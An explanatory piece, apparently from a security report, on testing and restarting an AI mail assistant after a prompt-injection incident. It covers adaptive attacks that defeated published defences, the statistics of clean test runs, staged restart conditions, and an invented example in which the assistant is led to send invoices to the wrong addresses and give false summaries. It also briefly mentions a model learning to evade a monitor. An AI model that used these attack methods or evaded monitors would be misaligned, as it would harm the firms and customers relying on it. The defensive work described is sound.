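In about 38% of the 571 failed attempts, the patch preserved the normal functions but left some form of the attack open. In another 21%, it stopped the attack but broke a normal function. For example, a flaw in LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, let an attacker get the model to generate a query with the database command ATTACH, which created files on the server. The repair program searched queries for dangerous words, so it also rejected harmless queries that contained the word "attach". The library's developers instead made the database block the action itself.

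In another case, a chat program displayed HTML from the model without removing harmful code. The repair program cleaned the HTML on the usual route to the screen, but messages that already had a certain wrapper took another route and were not cleaned. The developers' patch cleaned everything when it was displayed.

A check therefore works best where the action takes effect. For the mail assistant, that means checking the recipient and attachments in the code that sends mail, rather than searching the model's output for the word "invoice".

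Ma and colleagues replayed fixed malicious outputs in these tests instead of running a live model. The tests therefore don't measure how often a model would produce those outputs, but they are repeatable. A firm can also replay the tool calls it saved from an incident. If new code blocks a saved call once, it should block the same call every time, so only the parts of a repair that depend on the model need hundreds of runs.

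### Why passing a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence

A developer who adds a filter or retrains a model usually tests the defence on a published set of attacks. Those attacks predate the defence, whereas a real attacker can study it and change the attack until it works.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this matters. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their methods all repeat the same loop: propose some hostile texts, score how well each one works, keep the best, and use the results to propose better ones. They used four versions of it:

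- calculating changes to the text from the model's internal numbers;
- training an attacking model by rewarding it for successes;
- having a model rewrite the most successful texts;
- inviting more than 500 people to compete.

Most of the defences' designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. These are the results of the adaptive attacks:

| Type of defence | Defences | Adaptive attack success |
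|---|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
| Secret tests that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 76% for MELON |

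Spotlighting marks parts of the prompt to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defenses. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive attacks 96% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. When attackers knew how MELON worked, their success rate rose from 76% to 95%.

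People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the scenarios, the rewriting method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against a persistent human attacker.

These figures are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and in their tests of filters the attacking software could see the filter's confidence score. A stranger who emails the invented firm would not see that score. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, and they accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Their results are still a good reason to ignore claims of near-zero risk based on a fixed test.

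### Defences since 2025

Other teams have found much the same. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken, and found that good results against fixed attacks could disappear under adaptive ones.

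Some designers now attack their own defenses to test them. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document. Its designers used their full knowledge of the filter to write an attack that plants hostile text at both ends of the document, giving it two chances to get past the filter. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. This test is more informative than a fixed one, but it tried only one attack, and the designers presumably wanted that attack to fail.

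*RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, reports a less conclusive attempt. In most setups, the attacking software never had a success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The paper does not count this as a good result, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

The newest models resist older attacks well. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, report that attacks from Gray Swan's public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They built a stronger attacker, in which teams of AI agents try different texts, share notes and copy each other's best attempts. They tested it on 100 scenarios where the attacker's goal was to get the model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's vital signs during a request to book a tutor. The attacker could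 mislead even the most robust model, and every model was less resistant when more capable models ran the attack.

The tests show that attacks on an unchanged model can succeed more often as attackers' tools improve. They don't estimate the risk of theft from a complete product, because the researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external protections and a model may be more likely to make a harmless tool call than to steal an invoice.

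Checks outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary code that examined each reply before the user received it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But code can recognise a known secret much more easily than a false summary.

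Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the ordinary ones. The researchers say the result is consistent with code checks being harder to defeat but doesn't prove that they are. Nobody has yet run tests on these systems comparable to those that broke the 12 earlier defences.

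### How many clean runs a repair needs

Suppose the firm repairs the assistant and none of n independent test attacks succeeds. To rule out a success rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the firm needs a test that a system with that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so n has to be about 3/p. Setting p equal to the earlier limit of 3/n and solving for n gives the same result.

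Twenty clean runs are too few to accept a repair, because the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The invented assistant originally failed in about 10% of runs, so even if the firm changed nothing, it would have about a one in eight chance of seeing twenty clean runs.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Chance that 50 hostile messages include a success at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99.5% |
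| 5% | 59 | 92.3% |
| 1% | 299 | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.9% |

The last column shows why a rate under 1% may not be good enough if the attack does serious harm. The firm should base its target on the number of hostile messages it expects and the damage each success would do.

It should also set the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. If it allows one successful attack, it needs 473 runs instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1%. It can't run 299, see one success and then add a few more. Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If an engineer keeps making useless changes and runs 20 trials after each, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the first five rounds will have no successful attacks.

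### Comparing the repaired system with the old one

A clean result could also mean that the test was too easy. The firm should therefore run the same attacks on the old system, with the same model version and the same simulated tools. If the old system passes too, the test can't show that the repair helped.

Small samples are also weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose attacks succeed in 2 of 20 runs on the old system and in none of 20 on the new one. If the repair had no effect, both successes would still fall in the old system's runs 24% of the time. With 6 successes in 60 runs on the old system and none in 60 on the new one, that chance drops to 1.4%.

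The test also needs attacks that the engineer making the repair hasn't seen. Otherwise the engineer may unintentionally write a rule that fits only the examples they worked from. A colleague who fully understands the defences can write new messages that vary both the technique and the wording. Once the engineer changes the repair in response to those messages, the firm needs another unseen set for the final test. Nasr and colleagues also advise designers to try to break their own defences by hand, because designers are often in the best position to find the weaknesses.

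An assistant that refuses everything would pass every attack test, so the firm has to test ordinary work too. These tests should include legitimate requests that resemble the attack, such as a customer asking for a copy of an invoice. A filter that blocks such requests will annoy the clerk, who may then switch it off.

The firm should repeat the tests whenever the provider updates the model or the firm changes the assistant's instructions, tools or memory. Code checks should still block the same saved calls, but the model may misbehave more often or in new ways. Researchers rarely release their attack software, for fear of misuse, so published attacks are of limited help. Kurakin and colleagues note that almost no adaptive attacks can be reproduced when a new frontier model comes out. It is therefore worth the firm keeping its own collection of hostile messages.

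### Conditions for restarting

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA gives voluntary conditions for restarting an agent after an incident. Although the agencies didn't write them with prompt injection mainly in mind, most still make sense for a mail assistant. According to the National Law Review, an organisation should:

1. rebuild from verified copies of the model, the surrounding software and the tool settings;
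2. patch or report any vulnerability that the agent exploited;
3. confirm that monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing connections, permission limits and the means of shutting down all work;
4. check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions;
5. record the decision to restart and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all the chosen safeguards in place.

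Tests of the repair should at least replay the incident, but a control that would have blocked the first invoice may still miss a reworded attack or one that takes another route. The agencies also advise having both people and AI systems test the controls, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems. A firm that uses an AI agent to attack its repaired assistant should therefore have the agent attack a copy with simulated tools.

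Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* explains that if the incident happened during training, the correction should neither encourage the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect. A model that loses reward only when a monitor notices its misbehaviour might learn to avoid the monitor.

The Vanguard USA reports guidance that an organisation should resume only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. In a small firm, the owner makes that final decision. The owner may know less about the assistant than the engineer does, and so needs the evidence in plain language.

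Permissions can be restored in stages. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of five countries recommend deploying agents incrementally and reassessing them as threats change. Each stage should have conditions for advancing to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one.

### The repaired mail assistant

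In this invented example, the administrator permanently removes the permission to create public links, because the clerk hardly ever used it. The tool for deleting mail now moves messages to a holding folder that only the clerk can empty, and a new memory entry takes effect only after the clerk approves it on a separate screen. The administrator also writes a rule that allows outgoing mail only to addresses on the firm's customer list.

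She replays the saved tool calls from 9:14. The software blocks the calls to send the invoices and create the link, puts the supplier's message in the holding folder, and leaves the new memory entry pending approval.

A colleague then writes 60 hostile messages without having seen the incident's hidden text. One asks the assistant to send a customer's invoice to a different customer. Both customers are on the list, so the rule allows it. The administrator changes the rule so that an invoice can go only to its customer's address on file, and her colleague writes 60 new messages for the final test. They run each new message five times on the old system and five times on the repaired one, with simulated tools.

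| Result | Old system | Repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an invoice to the wrong address | 27 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Tried to send one, including successes | 66 of 300 | 63 of 300 |
| Gave a false summary without a warning | 12 of 300 | 11 of 300 |
| Completed an ordinary task | 93 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The model is about as easy to mislead as before, but the software now blocks the consequence. Seeing no failures in 300 runs puts the failure rate under 1% if all the runs were independent, but only under about 5% if the five repeats of each message always had the same result. The administrator relies less on this test than on the rule, which is short enough for her and her colleague to check line by line, and on having confirmed that the assistant has no other way to send files.

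The three extra failures on ordinary tasks all involve customers who recently changed their address. The clerk agrees to send those invoices by hand.

For the first two weeks, the assistant may only write drafts, which the clerk sends. If the log shows no attempt to get around the new rule, the assistant may then send replies without attachments to existing customers. Invoices still need both the clerk's approval and the code check. If the assistant sends anything that the rule should have blocked, it goes back to only reading mail.

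The repair does nothing about false summaries, which still occur in about 4% of the test runs. The owner could stop the assistant from reading strangers' mail, but he decides that its summaries are worth the risk if the clerk keeps confirming changes of bank details by phone. He signs a one-page record that lists this risk, the test results, the two stages and the person who can switch the assistant off. The record expires after three months, or sooner if the provider changes the model. The assistant then returns to read-only use until someone has repeated the tests.
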